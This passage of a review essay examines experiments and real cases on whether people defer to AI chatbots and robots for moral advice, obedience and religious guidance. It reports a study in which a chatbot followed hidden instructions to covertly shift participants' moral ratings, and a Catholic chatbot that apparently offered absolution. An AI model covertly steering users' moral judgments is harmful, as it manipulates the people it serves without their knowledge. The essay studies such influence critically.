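The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Krügel and colleagues published a similar result in 2026. Their study used what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT and a dilemma about sacrificing someone. Adding a short justification to the recommendation did not make it more persuasive.

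### Whether this is deference

Landes and colleagues conclude that the advice swayed people because the adviser had recommended something and nothing in the message looked obviously wrong. They rule out a good opinion of the adviser, since its record made no difference, and the persuasiveness of its reasons, since a bare recommendation worked about as well. They call this deference on a case-by-case basis and compare it to the way people check code from a chatbot just enough to see that it might work. They think this is a poor way to treat moral advice, for reasons that philosophers who object to moral deference would share.

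The study does not fully rule out the possibility that people reflected on the advice rather than deferring to it. The estimated effect was about 3 points larger for advice with good reasons than for advice with no reasons, and the study was too small to exclude a difference of 6 or 7 points, which would mean that reasons roughly doubled the effect. The "no reasons" message also reminded readers that one buyer had offered $200 and another $300, which gave them an obvious reason to prefer the higher offer. The recommendation to take the money may have prompted them to give that reason more weight, which would be reflection rather than deference.

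Participants may also have moved the slider because they thought they were expected to. They believed they were testing an adviser, and they had to answer the same question again straight after reading a recommendation. The studies had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how much people would have shifted anyway. This matters most for the absurd reasons, which may have pushed people towards altruism, although people may also become a little more altruistic when they reconsider the dilemma. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backlash and advise caution about it.

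Moral deference requires people to follow advice because of its source. If a philosopher, a chatbot and a seller of potted plants all have the same effect, it is hard to see how the source could explain it. A useful comparison would be a recommendation from a coin toss. If the coin toss influenced people just as much, the experiments would have shown that people are suggestible, not that they grant chatbots any moral authority.

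The studies also didn't test whether people follow an unexplained recommendation from an adviser with an absurd record, which would be the clearest case of undue deference. In the second study, the useless adviser eventually gave reasons, which people could fairly weigh whatever they thought of the adviser. In the third study, the adviser that gave no reasons had been sensible until then, so giving its recommendation some weight was not foolish. For now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that a plausible recommendation from almost any source slightly shifts people's moral judgments. People rarely just obey the advice. In the third study, the average answer after selfish advice was still 17 points on the altruistic side, whether or not the advice came with good reasons.

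People are poor judges of this influence. Participants in the third study mostly said the AI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds. They also said good reasons had made them rethink more than a bare recommendation had, but their answers moved by similar amounts in both cases. Surveys that ask people whether they trust chatbots on moral questions may therefore not show reliably how much chatbots influence them.

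### Pressure from a group and from a machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) write in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that Krügel and colleagues' participants had also underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. Venerina and Koch's team ran its own experiment at the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. It adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people hear a group give wrong answers before giving their own. The 165 participants faced 18 trolley-style dilemmas. A control group answered without influence, while others answered in a video call with six actors or after hearing robotic-voice recordings that they took to be an AI system. The recordings gave either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the recordings gave answers that went against the usual moral view.

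The paper concludes that an AI that explains itself sways people about as much as a human majority, and that an AI that gives bare answers sways them less. That would fit poorly with the finding that reasons added little to AdviceAI's influence, but the paper's definition of its conformity index does not support the conclusion. The index measures how far a person's answers were from those typical of the control group, and the paper treats a low score as high conformity. However, the researchers wrote the scripted answers to oppose the control group's, so anyone who went along with them should have scored high. On that reading, the AI that gave bare answers had the most influence, with a score of 1.56, and the human majority had the least, with 1.12. The paper may only have described its index wrongly, but neither ranking is reliable until that is clear.

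Another of its results does not depend on the index. Participants gave each answer aloud and also on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with less than 3 percent in both AI groups. Venerina and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI's reasoning changed people's real opinions, but the figures would look the same if people had ignored the AI in both answers. They do show that people felt much less need to feign agreement with a machine. "What is AI going to do to me?" one participant said. "A crowd might judge me." A chatbot on a private phone cannot exert this kind of pressure as a congregation or classroom can, so any authority it has must depend more on what people actually believe about it.

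### Five-minute conversations

A conversation allows more persuasion than four sentences of advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight minor wrongs from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the wrong and followed hidden instructions to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the wrong again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the wrongs a third time about two weeks later.

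When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only some participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average rating barely changed after the neutral chats.

These figures need careful interpretation because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again, with or without persuasion. The average for the neutral chats doesn't show this drift because upward and downward movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary analysis comparing ratings that had started on the same side of the scale. Immediately after the conversation, persuasion had a clear effect in both directions. Over the next two weeks, however, severe ratings also softened for wrongs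 that the chatbot had never discussed, so some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without persuasion. Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were small enough to be chance.

The experiment suggests that a chatbot told to shift people's judgments can do so within minutes, and that at least part of the shift may last two weeks. It does not show that a chatbot is better at this than a person, because no participants discussed the same wrongs with a human who had the same instructions.

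The experiment by Teng and colleagues also tests persuasion more than deference. The chatbot was instructed to ask questions, raise overlooked considerations and never reveal which way it was steering. On the surface, this closely resembles the Socratic adviser that some philosophers prefer. Participants reached their own verdicts, but the chatbot had selected what they thought about. They rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as equally likable and convincing. The researchers take this to mean that participants did not notice the steering, but that is uncertain, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

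### Enforcing rules and making moral decisions

People seem more willing to let AI apply moral rules than decide what the rules should be. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had appointed either an AI system or a human executive to keep their business ethical, for example by checking working conditions in factories. In the first study, 259 people were slightly more willing to buy shoes from the company with the AI (4.9 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). The gap was larger for a bank (5.2 versus 4.2). Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives, which statistically accounted for part of its advantage with the bank.

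The comparison in these studies favored the AI, because participants knew that the company paid its executives according to profits and so had good reason to suspect the human. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by telling some participants that the adviser, whether human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethics. The small gap in willingness to buy stayed the same, although it should have disappeared if motives were the whole explanation. People may find it hard to believe that a machine is greedy, or they may prefer the AI for some other reason.

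The fifth study is the most relevant to moral authority because it directly compared enforcing ethical standards with defining them. Of 302 Americans, about half read that a clothing company had adopted outside standards on forced labour and fair treatment and needed someone to enforce them. The rest read that the company had no standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 for enforcing standards and 34 for defining them. Participants were therefore roughly evenly divided about who should enforce standards, but clearly preferred a human to define them.

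This fits Weber's account of legal-rational authority and its impersonal officials quite well. Of those who considered the enforcement role, 35 percent mentioned the AI's lack of selfish motives, compared with 18 percent for the other role. When an AI enforces rules, the authority belongs mainly to the rules, which people have already made and can look up. Without rules to enforce, the AI's impersonality is no longer an advantage, and about half of the participants said that moral decisions need human feeling or judgment. A chatbot that tells a Catholic what canon law requires should therefore meet less resistance than one that tells her whether to forgive her sister. The experiments do not yet show this, because participants judged a company as customers, and the AI had no power over them and gave them no advice.

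### Bodies, roles and relationships

A machine does not seem to need a body to appear morally competent. Delphi, an experimental system from the Allen Institute, answers moral questions with a verdict. When people questioned it through either a humanlike robot or a website, they rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered both trustworthy. But they were hesitant to rely on such a system in future, and they saw its lack of justifications as a weakness. Because both versions scored highly, it is unclear whether the robot's body added anything. A body might matter more in a rite, where a machine has to be physically present and act, than in counsel, where people mainly want an answer.

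None of the advisers in these experiments was a priest, a teacher or anyone else participants already looked to for guidance. Frederick Shields had a doctorate but held no office, and AdviceAI was not backed by an institution that participants respected. Weber's predictions about tradition and the charisma of office therefore remain untested for advice, although researchers could easily add a condition in which a participant's own church had approved the chatbot.

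Participants also had little experience with their advisers. In the AdviceAI studies, they had three exchanges with AdviceAI before the final recommendation, and those in Hong Kong talked with chatbots for about forty minutes in total. Someone who has consulted the same chatbot every evening for a year has a much longer record to judge it by, and perhaps some affection for it. The finding that an adviser's record hardly matters may not hold for a record that long.

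Participants also did not have to live with the result. Someone who decides that the laptop should go to the higher bidder does not disappoint a real uncle, so they have little reason not to move the slider a few points in response to advice. People facing a real choice might examine the advice more closely. They might also be more easily swayed, since people who seek advice are often undecided, while most participants were given it without asking. Researchers could learn more by recruiting people with a real decision to make and randomly assigning them to talk to a chatbot, a pastor or nobody. But they could not ethically give these people advice they knew to be bad, so the experiment would show who influences real decisions but not whether people can resist bad advice.

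## Experiments with robots and AI in teaching roles

None of the chatbots that gave moral advice in these experiments was in charge of anybody, whereas teachers are in charge of their pupils and also know things that their pupils don't. According to Weggemans (2025) in *Computer says no*, the philosopher R. S. Peters distinguished these two kinds of authority in 1958. Someone is "an authority" if their knowledge leads others to believe what they say, and "in authority" if their post entitles them to tell others what to do. A person can have either kind without the other. For example, a history teacher who covers a chemistry lesson is in authority over the class without being an authority on chemistry.

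### What an AI tutor takes over from a teacher

An AI tutor mainly takes over the teacher's role as an authority on a subject. It explains fractions and corrects mistakes, but it cannot keep a pupil in at break or call her parents. But the school can give it some power over the class. If a teacher tells pupils to follow the tutor's instructions for the next half hour, a pupil who ignores the tutor is also disobeying the teacher.

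De Castell (1982) argued against Peters that the authority teachers seem to get from superior knowledge is really an extension of the school's power. For example, a pupil may write that a whale is a mammal mostly because the exam requires it. If de Castell is right, pupils might defer less to the same tutoring software at home than at school, even on fractions. Curren (2004), in *Reconciling Feminist and Socio-political Grounds of Classroom Authority*, distinguishes what gives a teacher the right to govern a classroom from what makes pupils cooperate. A likable tutor could get pupils to cooperate without having any right to direct their behaviour.

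Neither position amounts to moral authority. Knowing chemistry does not qualify a teacher to say whether lying is wrong, and having the right to demand silence does not entitle a teacher to be believed. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1922), in *Education and Sociology*, linked teaching to morality more directly. He thought that children start life with no inclination to restrain themselves for other people's sake, and that society gives them one through education. Because children cannot yet feel the demands of adult life, they learn what duty is from parents and teachers, who have to embody it. Durkheim compared the teacher, who interprets the great moral ideas of his time and country, to a priest, who interprets his god. In his view, the purpose of the teacher's authority is to help children govern themselves later.

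An AI tutor would struggle to meet two of Durkheim's conditions for a teacher's moral authority. First, teachers must believe in the importance of their task, which pupils notice in their words and gestures. Durkheim denied that the power to punish gives a teacher this authority, because fear of punishment is not respect. A machine has no belief in its task to show, which may also have been the problem with robot preachers. Second, teachers must speak for a particular society. Durkheim wanted the state to make sure that schools taught the principles its citizens already shared, such as respect for reason, science and democratic morality. If a company sells the same tutor in forty countries, it is unclear whose morality the tutor passes on.

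Societies can be wrong, and a teacher who sincerely passed on the morality of a racially segregated town would have met both conditions. Durkheim's account still gives a reason to worry more about machines that teach children than about machines that advise adults. An adult who asks a chatbot about her brother can compare the answer with her own conscience, while a child is still forming one.

Pupils can respond to a teacher in several ways that look alike to the teacher. A girl who stops talking because the teacher told her to has obeyed, even if she thinks the rule is silly. If she repeats her classmates' wrong answer so as not to stand out, she has conformed. If she comes to think that copying homework is wrong, and still thinks so at home when nobody is checking, she has adopted a value. Researchers have mostly measured obedience and conformity, although adopting values matters most for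 moral authority.

### Children who agreed with three robots

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's conformity experiment with robots. Participants said which of three lines on a screen was as long as a fourth. Three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall, sat at the same table and answered first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

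The researchers first tested 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, twenty sat with three people who were secretly working for the researchers, and twenty sat with the robots. Adults made more mistakes when the other people gave wrong answers, and 83 percent of those mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect.

The results were different for 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth, England. Those who sat with the robots made more mistakes than those who answered alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. The robots clearly influenced some answers, since 74 percent of the children's mistakes in these rounds matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched about half the time, because each round had only two wrong lines.

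Vollmer suggested to the science writer Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also had no group of children who sat with other children, because child actors are hard to train to give wrong answers convincingly. The robots may therefore have influenced the children either more or much less than classmates would have.

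The children also gave their answers aloud. Asch found that people tend to resist a group when they write their answers privately, so some of the children may have seen the right line and named the wrong one anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't support a claim as strong as Durkheim's comparison of a child to a hypnotised person, who has few ideas of her own to resist a suggestion with.

Children might conform more on moral questions than on questions about lines. Asch found that people conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, and a child cannot look at a screen to check whether telling on a friend is wrong. They might instead conform less, because a seven-year-old may feel strongly about fairness and not care about the length of a line. There is little evidence for either possibility, since Vollmer and colleagues asked only about lines.

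Adults may be less resistant than this experiment suggests. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, point out that people will rarely be alone among several robots. They studied groups in which robots were the minority and concluded that a robot can lead adults to conform. A classroom with thirty pupils and one AI tutor is closer to their setup than to Vollmer's.

### Robots that give orders

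In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, participants played teachers. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but many participants continued despite their misgivings. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński ran a milder version in which either a professor or a humanoid robot gave the orders.

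Ninety percent of participants pressed all ten buttons on a shock generator, whether a professor or a robot was in charge, according to Science in Poland. The few who refused stopped between the seventh and ninth buttons. But each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. When nearly everyone obeys, it is also hard for one authority to get more obedience than another.

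Researchers at the University of Manitoba, in Canada, gave participants the dull task of changing the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a small robot with a childlike voice. Whenever someone tried to stop, the experimenter went through four prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The researchers write in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46 percent of those the robot supervised kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, even after saying they wanted to quit.

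*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to machines that looked nothing like people. In 2025 Konrad Maj and colleagues gave a similar task to people supervised either by a human or by Pepper, the robot model that preached in the Singapore temple.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% (small humanoid), 38% (disc-shaped robot), 50% (computer server) |
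| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving ten electric shocks | 90% | 90% |

People also worked more slowly for Pepper, renaming 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, where Maj works. Some who obeyed the robot may have stayed in their seats without making much effort.

In an experiment closer to teaching, Haring and colleagues (2019) had a human or a robot coach people who were learning to find targets in blurry radar images, and encourage them to continue when they wanted to stop. People practised for about 28 minutes with a human coach and 10 or 11 minutes with a robot. Together, these experiments suggest that people will do quite a lot for a robot, but usually less than they would for a person.

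The Manitoba prompts began only when a participant tried to quit, so anyone who carried on after the fourth may have been giving in to nagging rather than deferring to authority. By Arendt's standard, a teacher who has to say "sit down" four times is no longer relying on authority. Giving in to nagging would still matter in a school, since software can repeat a prompt indefinitely, but it would not show that pupils thought the software had a right to their obedience.

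### Whether people obeyed the robot or the researchers

Before the robot gave any orders, participants had agreed to help human researchers, usually in a university laboratory. Even the last prompt gave the experiment's requirements as the reason to obey. Someone who renamed files for 80 minutes may have been keeping her agreement with the researchers and treating the robot's orders as theirs. Participants obeyed a server about as much as a humanoid robot, which fits this explanation. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body and suggest that obedience depended more on how much authority people thought the machine had.

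The human experimenters had the same university's backing as the robot, yet they got more obedience in both file-renaming experiments. The researchers' authority therefore cannot fully explain the results. People may give a person extra authority for being human, or they may have seen the man in the lab coat as one of the researchers and the robot as equipment.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the children, who may have gone along with the robots because the adult experimenter had given the robots authority. The experimenter called the robots by name and made eye contact with them, as if they were participants. The researchers reply that robots usually belong to someone and may pass on their owner's influence. That reply is reasonable for an AI tutor in a classroom, which always has the school's authority behind it, but we can learn little from it about a chatbot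 that a child uses alone at home.

Researchers could test whether a robot has authority of its own by varying how much human backing it has. In a Milgram-style experiment with 160 people, Doliński found that participants obeyed a human experimenter more when the experimenter was physically present. A similar experiment could keep the robot in the room and vary whether the researchers stay, leave the building or say they don't mind if participants stop. If obedience collapsed in the last case, the robot would have little authority of its own. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, however, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) question how far a university's prestige explains obedience to human experimenters. If it explains little there, it probably does not explain most of the obedience to robots.

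Giving a robot formal power may reduce its influence. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers on attention and memory tasks. It persuaded them more when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. In Peters's terms, people were less willing to treat the robot as "an authority" when it was "in authority". If a school lets an AI tutor award marks, pupils might therefore do what it asks but believe it less.

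### Robots that advise honesty

Schools also try to make children honest, and a group led by Boyoung Kim has studied whether robots can do this for adults. In their first study, Kim, Wen and colleagues, in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, had to infer cheating from the overall percentages in each group. The group later ran an online experiment that recorded who had lied. It asked 663 people to roll a virtual die and report the first number for a bonus, which rose from 10 cents for a one to 90 cents for a five but was nothing for a six. Before playing, participants watched a video in which a person or a robot gave them either no advice or one of three short pieces of moral advice:

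- The rule version told them that cheating for a bigger bonus was morally wrong.
- The identity version warned that cheating "will make you a cheater."
- The role version, based on Confucian ethics, said that a good member of their community of online workers would not cheat at the others' expense.

Only the role version of the advice reduced cheating, and only when a person gave it. In that case, the odds of cheating were 62 percent lower than without advice, with a plausible range of 5 to 86 percent. The evidence is weak because the result barely reached statistical significance and the researchers had tested several kinds of advice. They also compared each adviser with its own no-advice group and did not report a direct test of the human against the robot. The experiment therefore does not establish that people respond better to moral advice from a human than from a robot.

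There is better evidence that the robot's advice failed. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) found no reduction in cheating across three studies, even when they first introduced the robot as having moral capacities. Participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. If they are right, a school that advertised its AI tutor as morally wise might lead students to cheat more. But the link between perceived moral capacity and cheating comes from comparing participants with one another, so some other difference between them could explain it.

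Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments in which a chatbot's advice shifted adults' moral judgments. Participants lost nothing by moving a slider about an imaginary laptop, while a player who honestly reported a six lost her whole bonus. Nearly everyone also knows that lying for money is wrong, so the robot's advice could only have worked by making people act on what they already believed.

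Robots may do better when they ask people to be generous. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, a robot encouraged students to donate lottery tickets to a charity event at their university. Advice about their role as students led to more donations than advice about rules. Because the experiment compared the two kinds of advice with each other, the difference may have arisen because the advice about rules put students off, rather than because the advice about roles persuaded them. Students who felt closest to their fellow students gave less after hearing the advice about rules, which fits this explanation. They may have disliked being told to do something they would have done anyway.

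Role-based advice may also need the kind of follow-up that good teachers provide. Wen, Kim and colleagues found signs that the advice works better when people do a reflective exercise, and that practising afterwards may help them grow into the role. This is closer to moral education than a single sentence of advice before a game, and the learner does more of the work.

Supervision is a simpler way to get honest behaviour. *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (Petisca, 2020) found that a robot watching for cheating reduced it, while one that only kept participants company and gave them instructions did not. A watchful robot can thus get people to obey without changing their view of cheating. Pupils likewise stop copying when the teacher is watching, but may start again afterwards.

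### What a trial of moral influence would have to measure

No child in these experiments was asked whether an act was right or wrong, or was able to discuss the question with a machine. The large trials of AI tutors from 2026, by Google DeepMind in Sierra Leone, Oreopoulos and Low in Tennessee, and Liu and colleagues at an American university, measured test scores or grades rather than values.

A trial of moral influence would have to ask pupils moral questions before they used the tutor, soon afterwards and again some months later. Pupils should answer in private, since Asch's work shows how much an audience can matter. The best questions would be ones on which reasonable parents disagree, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in a test. Theft would be a poor topic, because nobody should try to teach children that it is fine, and pupils who opposed it after the trial could have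 learned that anywhere. With parents' consent, researchers could give one group a tutor that favours loyalty and another group a tutor that favours reporting, and see whether the two groups' answers diverge.

To distinguish deference from being convinced, some pupils would get only the tutor's opinion, while others would also get its reasons. All of them would then explain their view and apply it to a new case, such as a cousin who took money from a shop. Other classes would hear the same opinions and reasons from a human teacher, so that researchers could tell whether the machine made any difference. The trial would have to assign whole classes at random, because pupils in the same class talk to each other.

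The trial could also examine where the tutor's influence comes from. In some classes, the teacher would introduce it as part of the school, and in others pupils would use it as an optional extra. A version that made occasional arithmetic mistakes would show whether pupils who trust a tutor on fractions also trust it about friendship. Adults in the AdviceAI experiments seemed to care little about an adviser's record, but children may not separate the subjects so clearly.

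Finally, the researchers would have to watch what pupils do, since a child can learn the expected answer without acting on it. Months later, they might let pupils mark their own quizzes with the tutor switched off and the teacher out of the room, then compare the marks with copies of the original answers.

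## Robot clergy and religious chatbots in use

Temples, churches and companies have used religious robots and chatbots without experimental controls, so their experience is weaker evidence than an experiment would give about what makes people defer. But it covers matters that experimenters rarely study, such as who will sponsor a machine, what title they give it and why they take it away.

### Two robots that temples run

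Priests at Kodaiji temple pray and prostrate themselves before the robot Mindar as they would before any other image of Kannon, the goddess of mercy, according to *Dis- and Re-Embodiment in Religious Practices*. A visitor who sees this before the sermon learns how the temple wants people to regard the robot. Pauline Cheong, who studies religion and communication at Arizona State University, writes in The Conversation's *AI won't be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam any time soon* that the head priest named the robot after Kannon. The temple developed it with Osaka University at a cost of about a million dollars.

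The same paper notes that Mindar has caused less concern than other robots in religious roles, and attributes this to the deity it represents, Kannon, rather than to the machine itself. In the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, Kannon appears in many different forms, so a robot can be another of them. Mindar's exposed aluminium skeleton may also help, since it keeps people from mistaking the robot for a monk. Even so, visitors in the donation study at the temple found Mindar less credible than the human preachers. Its designers have planned to add machine learning, which would let it go beyond its fixed sermon but could also lead it to make errors that it can't make now.

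Longquan temple in Beijing introduced a robot monk named Xian'er in late 2015. It was based on a cartoon character created by one of the temple's monks, and AI experts from Chinese universities and a technology company helped develop it. The robot is two feet tall, wears saffron-yellow robes, recites mantras and answers questions about Buddhism. The arms on early models did little except point to a touchscreen on the chest, but a 2018 model could move its arms and respond more flexibly. People can also ask Xian'er questions through the messaging service WeChat. The temple's master rejected the charge that religious AI was sacrilegious and presented the robot as a way to spread Buddhist teachings.

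Cheong watched the robot Xian'er at work and reports in the Social Science Research Council's *(Re)membering Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that nuns and volunteers had to set it up, look after its battery and step in when conversations broke down. One helper suggested simpler wording for Cheong's questions, and another fetched a microphone. When the robot couldn't understand a question, one of its stock replies was that it needed to check with its master.

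This stock reply probably protects the robot's standing, because novices are expected to take hard questions to their teachers, whereas a chatbot that invents a scripture loses authority if anyone notices. The reply also reminds visitors that the teacher is in charge. Cheong's observations concern how the temple staged the robot and don't show whether its answers changed visitors' minds.

### BlessU-2 and its guestbook

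The Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau contributed the robot BlessU-2 to the 2017 exhibition marking 500 years since the Reformation. Nord, Ess and colleagues describe it in *Robotics in Christian Religious Practice* as basically a recycled cash machine that ran on simple algorithms. Visitors chose a language, a male or female voice and one of four kinds of blessing: traditional, companionship, encouragement or renewal. The robot then picked one of about ten Bible verses at random, raised its arms, shone lights from its palms, recited the verse and offered a printout. Visitors who found their verse uncannily apt had therefore made the connection themselves, although a believer might reply that God can work through chance.

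More than 10,000 people had some contact with the robot, and 1,923 of them left handwritten comments. The researchers classed 51 percent of the comments as positive, 29 percent as neutral and 20 percent as negative. They used a guestbook instead of a questionnaire to avoid steering visitors with set questions.

Visitors could praise the exhibit in the guestbook without accepting the blessing. One visitor whose comment counted as positive called the robot an original idea and also reported feeling "genuinely" blessed, but others may have liked only the idea. Another wrote of believing in personal blessings, which only a human being could pass on. The researchers classed that comment as neutral, although the visitor was denying that the robot could bless anyone. The 51 percent therefore measures goodwill towards the installation, and the share of visitors who thought a machine had really blessed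 them could be much smaller. Fewer than one visitor in five commented. Visitors also received their blessings in front of onlookers, which may have encouraged some of them to treat the experience as a joke.

The church had made BlessU-2 look like a machine so that nobody would think it was meant to replace pastors. Visitors still mostly disliked the way it imitated a pastor's gestures, because this made them think of pastors being replaced. Some Hindus had a similar complaint about a robotic arm at India's Ganpati festival the same year. The arm performed aarti, a rite in which a worshipper moves a lamp in circles before a deity. The Mumbai priest Santosh Rao said that only someone with a physical handicap would need such a robot, and the scholar Herman Tull objected that the performer has to engage with the deity mentally as well as make the movements.

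These objections weaken the idea that rites are the easiest part of a priest's work to give to a machine. A rite may contain no argument for the congregation to assess, but many believers think somebody has to mean it, so for them a robot that performs every gesture perfectly still leaves out the essential part.

### A church service written by ChatGPT

In early summer 2023, about 300 people attended a 40-minute service at St Paul's Church in Fürth, Germany, that ChatGPT had largely written. Avatars on a screen led the prayers, music and preaching. Jonas Simmerlein, the University of Vienna theologian who devised the event, estimated that about 98 percent of it came from the machine, according to This Is Tucson. That estimate doesn't account for the setting and the congregation, which gave the words much of their standing. The service took place in a nineteenth-century church as part of a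 national Protestant convention, and the worshippers already knew what to do.

Worthy News' *Artificial Intelligence Leads Church Service In Germany* reports that people at a service led by AI avatars stood for the creed and the blessing without being told to, though some seemed uneasy during the Lord's Prayer. One attendee complained afterwards that there had been "no heart and no soul." Those who stood may have accepted the avatars as ministers, but people who have stood for the creed every Sunday since childhood may also do so out of habit, or because they are addressing God and don't much care who is leading them.

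In *Sacred Meets Synthetic*, Simmerlein (2024) combined a survey of the participants with two questionnaires that allowed open answers. Most responses were sceptical, although some participants reported spiritual experiences. Participants worried about technical limitations, the replacement of humans, theological bias in the language model and the lack of personality and emotion. Many had mixed feelings about whether they had been part of a community. Younger people found the service more attractive, while older people found it more stimulating.

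Simmerlein was studying his own event, but he had little reason to exaggerate the scepticism. The bigger limitation is that the attendees had queued for an hour to see something new. A congregation that got the same avatars every week without asking for them might be much less patient.

Congregations also can't assume that a general chatbot will perform the same religious role each time. ChatGPT's service in Fürth included a blessing, but when a Lutheran church in Helsinki held an AI service in 2025, ChatGPT refused to give blessings or absolution (Salina Post, 2025). The difference may have come from the instructions or from changes to the model. If it came from the model, a software company had in effect decided which parts of a minister's role ChatGPT would perform.

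### An AI Jesus in a confessional

For two months in 2024, visitors to a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, could enter a confessional and talk to an AI Jesus. Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues built it with the local Catholic church, as they describe in *Deus in Machina*. When a visitor closed the door, bells rang and a bearded, long-haired man appeared on a screen behind the lattice. The team had made this avatar from a video of one of its members.

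Software turned the visitor's speech into text, removed names and other identifying words, and searched for relevant Bible verses. GPT-4o then wrote a reply, which the avatar spoke in the visitor's language. In hidden instructions, the builders told the model that it was Jesus Christ, "acting as a pastoral mediator", and that it should support people who were struggling and challenge those who wanted to grow. They also used a handbook of pastoral psychology to script the stages of each conversation, which began with a greeting and ended after a set number of turns with a prayer or blessing. They did not script the avatar's words, and could not fully control them even after revising the instructions many times.

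The church was inconsistent about how much authority the avatar had. It put the avatar in a confessional and let it bless people as Jesus. But staff told visitors that this was not a confession and not to give personal details, and a theologian was often there to talk with them afterwards. Visitors asked about love, the afterlife, war and sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, according to FOX 13 News' *AI Jesus*. Someone who asks about the abuse in a Catholic chapel may well be testing the church rather than seeking guidance.

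The best-known result, as The Independent reported it, is that two thirds of those who used the booth had a spiritual experience. Government Technology attributes the figure to feedback from more than 230 people, while the installation held about 900 conversations. Two thirds of 230 is about 150 people, or one for every six conversations. Visitors who gave no feedback may have felt the same, but people who were moved are probably more willing than bored visitors to stay and fill in a form.

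The two-thirds figure does not appear in the builders' paper. The paper's favourable ratings come from an earlier test in which 18 people talked to a voice in a closed room, without a face or a confessional, so the ratings cannot show how much either added. One participant thought Jesus was too important a figure for regular use. In the chapel, visitors complained that the avatar sometimes answered in the wrong language and that its replies lacked depth. A local reporter found some replies trite and repetitive.

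People can also have a spiritual experience without deferring to anyone on a moral question, as when organ music moves a worshipper to tears. Most visitors came only once, and some were tourists who had travelled to see the installation, so they treated it more like an exhibition than an adviser. The transcripts would be more informative than the feedback forms because they would show how often visitors asked what they ought to do and whether they argued with the answer, but the builders had not fully analysed them when they wrote the paper.

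### Father Justin and his title

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, which runs Catholic.com, introduced "Father Justin", an animated AI priest that answered questions about the faith. Madhiha Anis reports in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (2026), an article for Religion News Service, that in at least one conversation the chatbot heard a user's confession and replied with what sounded like absolution. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can give absolution. Catholic Answers said it had not expected users to ask for this. It removed the title "Father" and, according to EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun*, every reference to the character as a priest.

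The AI Jesus had a far more exalted persona, sat in a confessional and gave blessings, but the church in Lucerne kept it running for the full two months. The comparison suggests that a divine persona can cause less trouble than a modest clerical title. Catholics are used to seeing Jesus in paintings and played by actors, so visitors could treat the avatar as another representation. "Father" is the title of an office that a bishop confers, so the objections to it are what one would expect from the charisma of office.

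Other differences between the two chatbots could also explain the different reactions to them. The AI Jesus was temporary, its makers called it art, and staff were nearby to explain what it was. Father Justin was a website that anyone could use alone. The reaction to Father Justin also came from vocal critics, who may not have been typical of its users. Catholic Answers could have learned more from its own records, because it had run a chatbot both with and without a priestly title. If users asked fewer questions about their own conduct after the title was removed, that would suggest the title had given the answers some of their authority.

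### Islamic chatbots, from study aids to rulings

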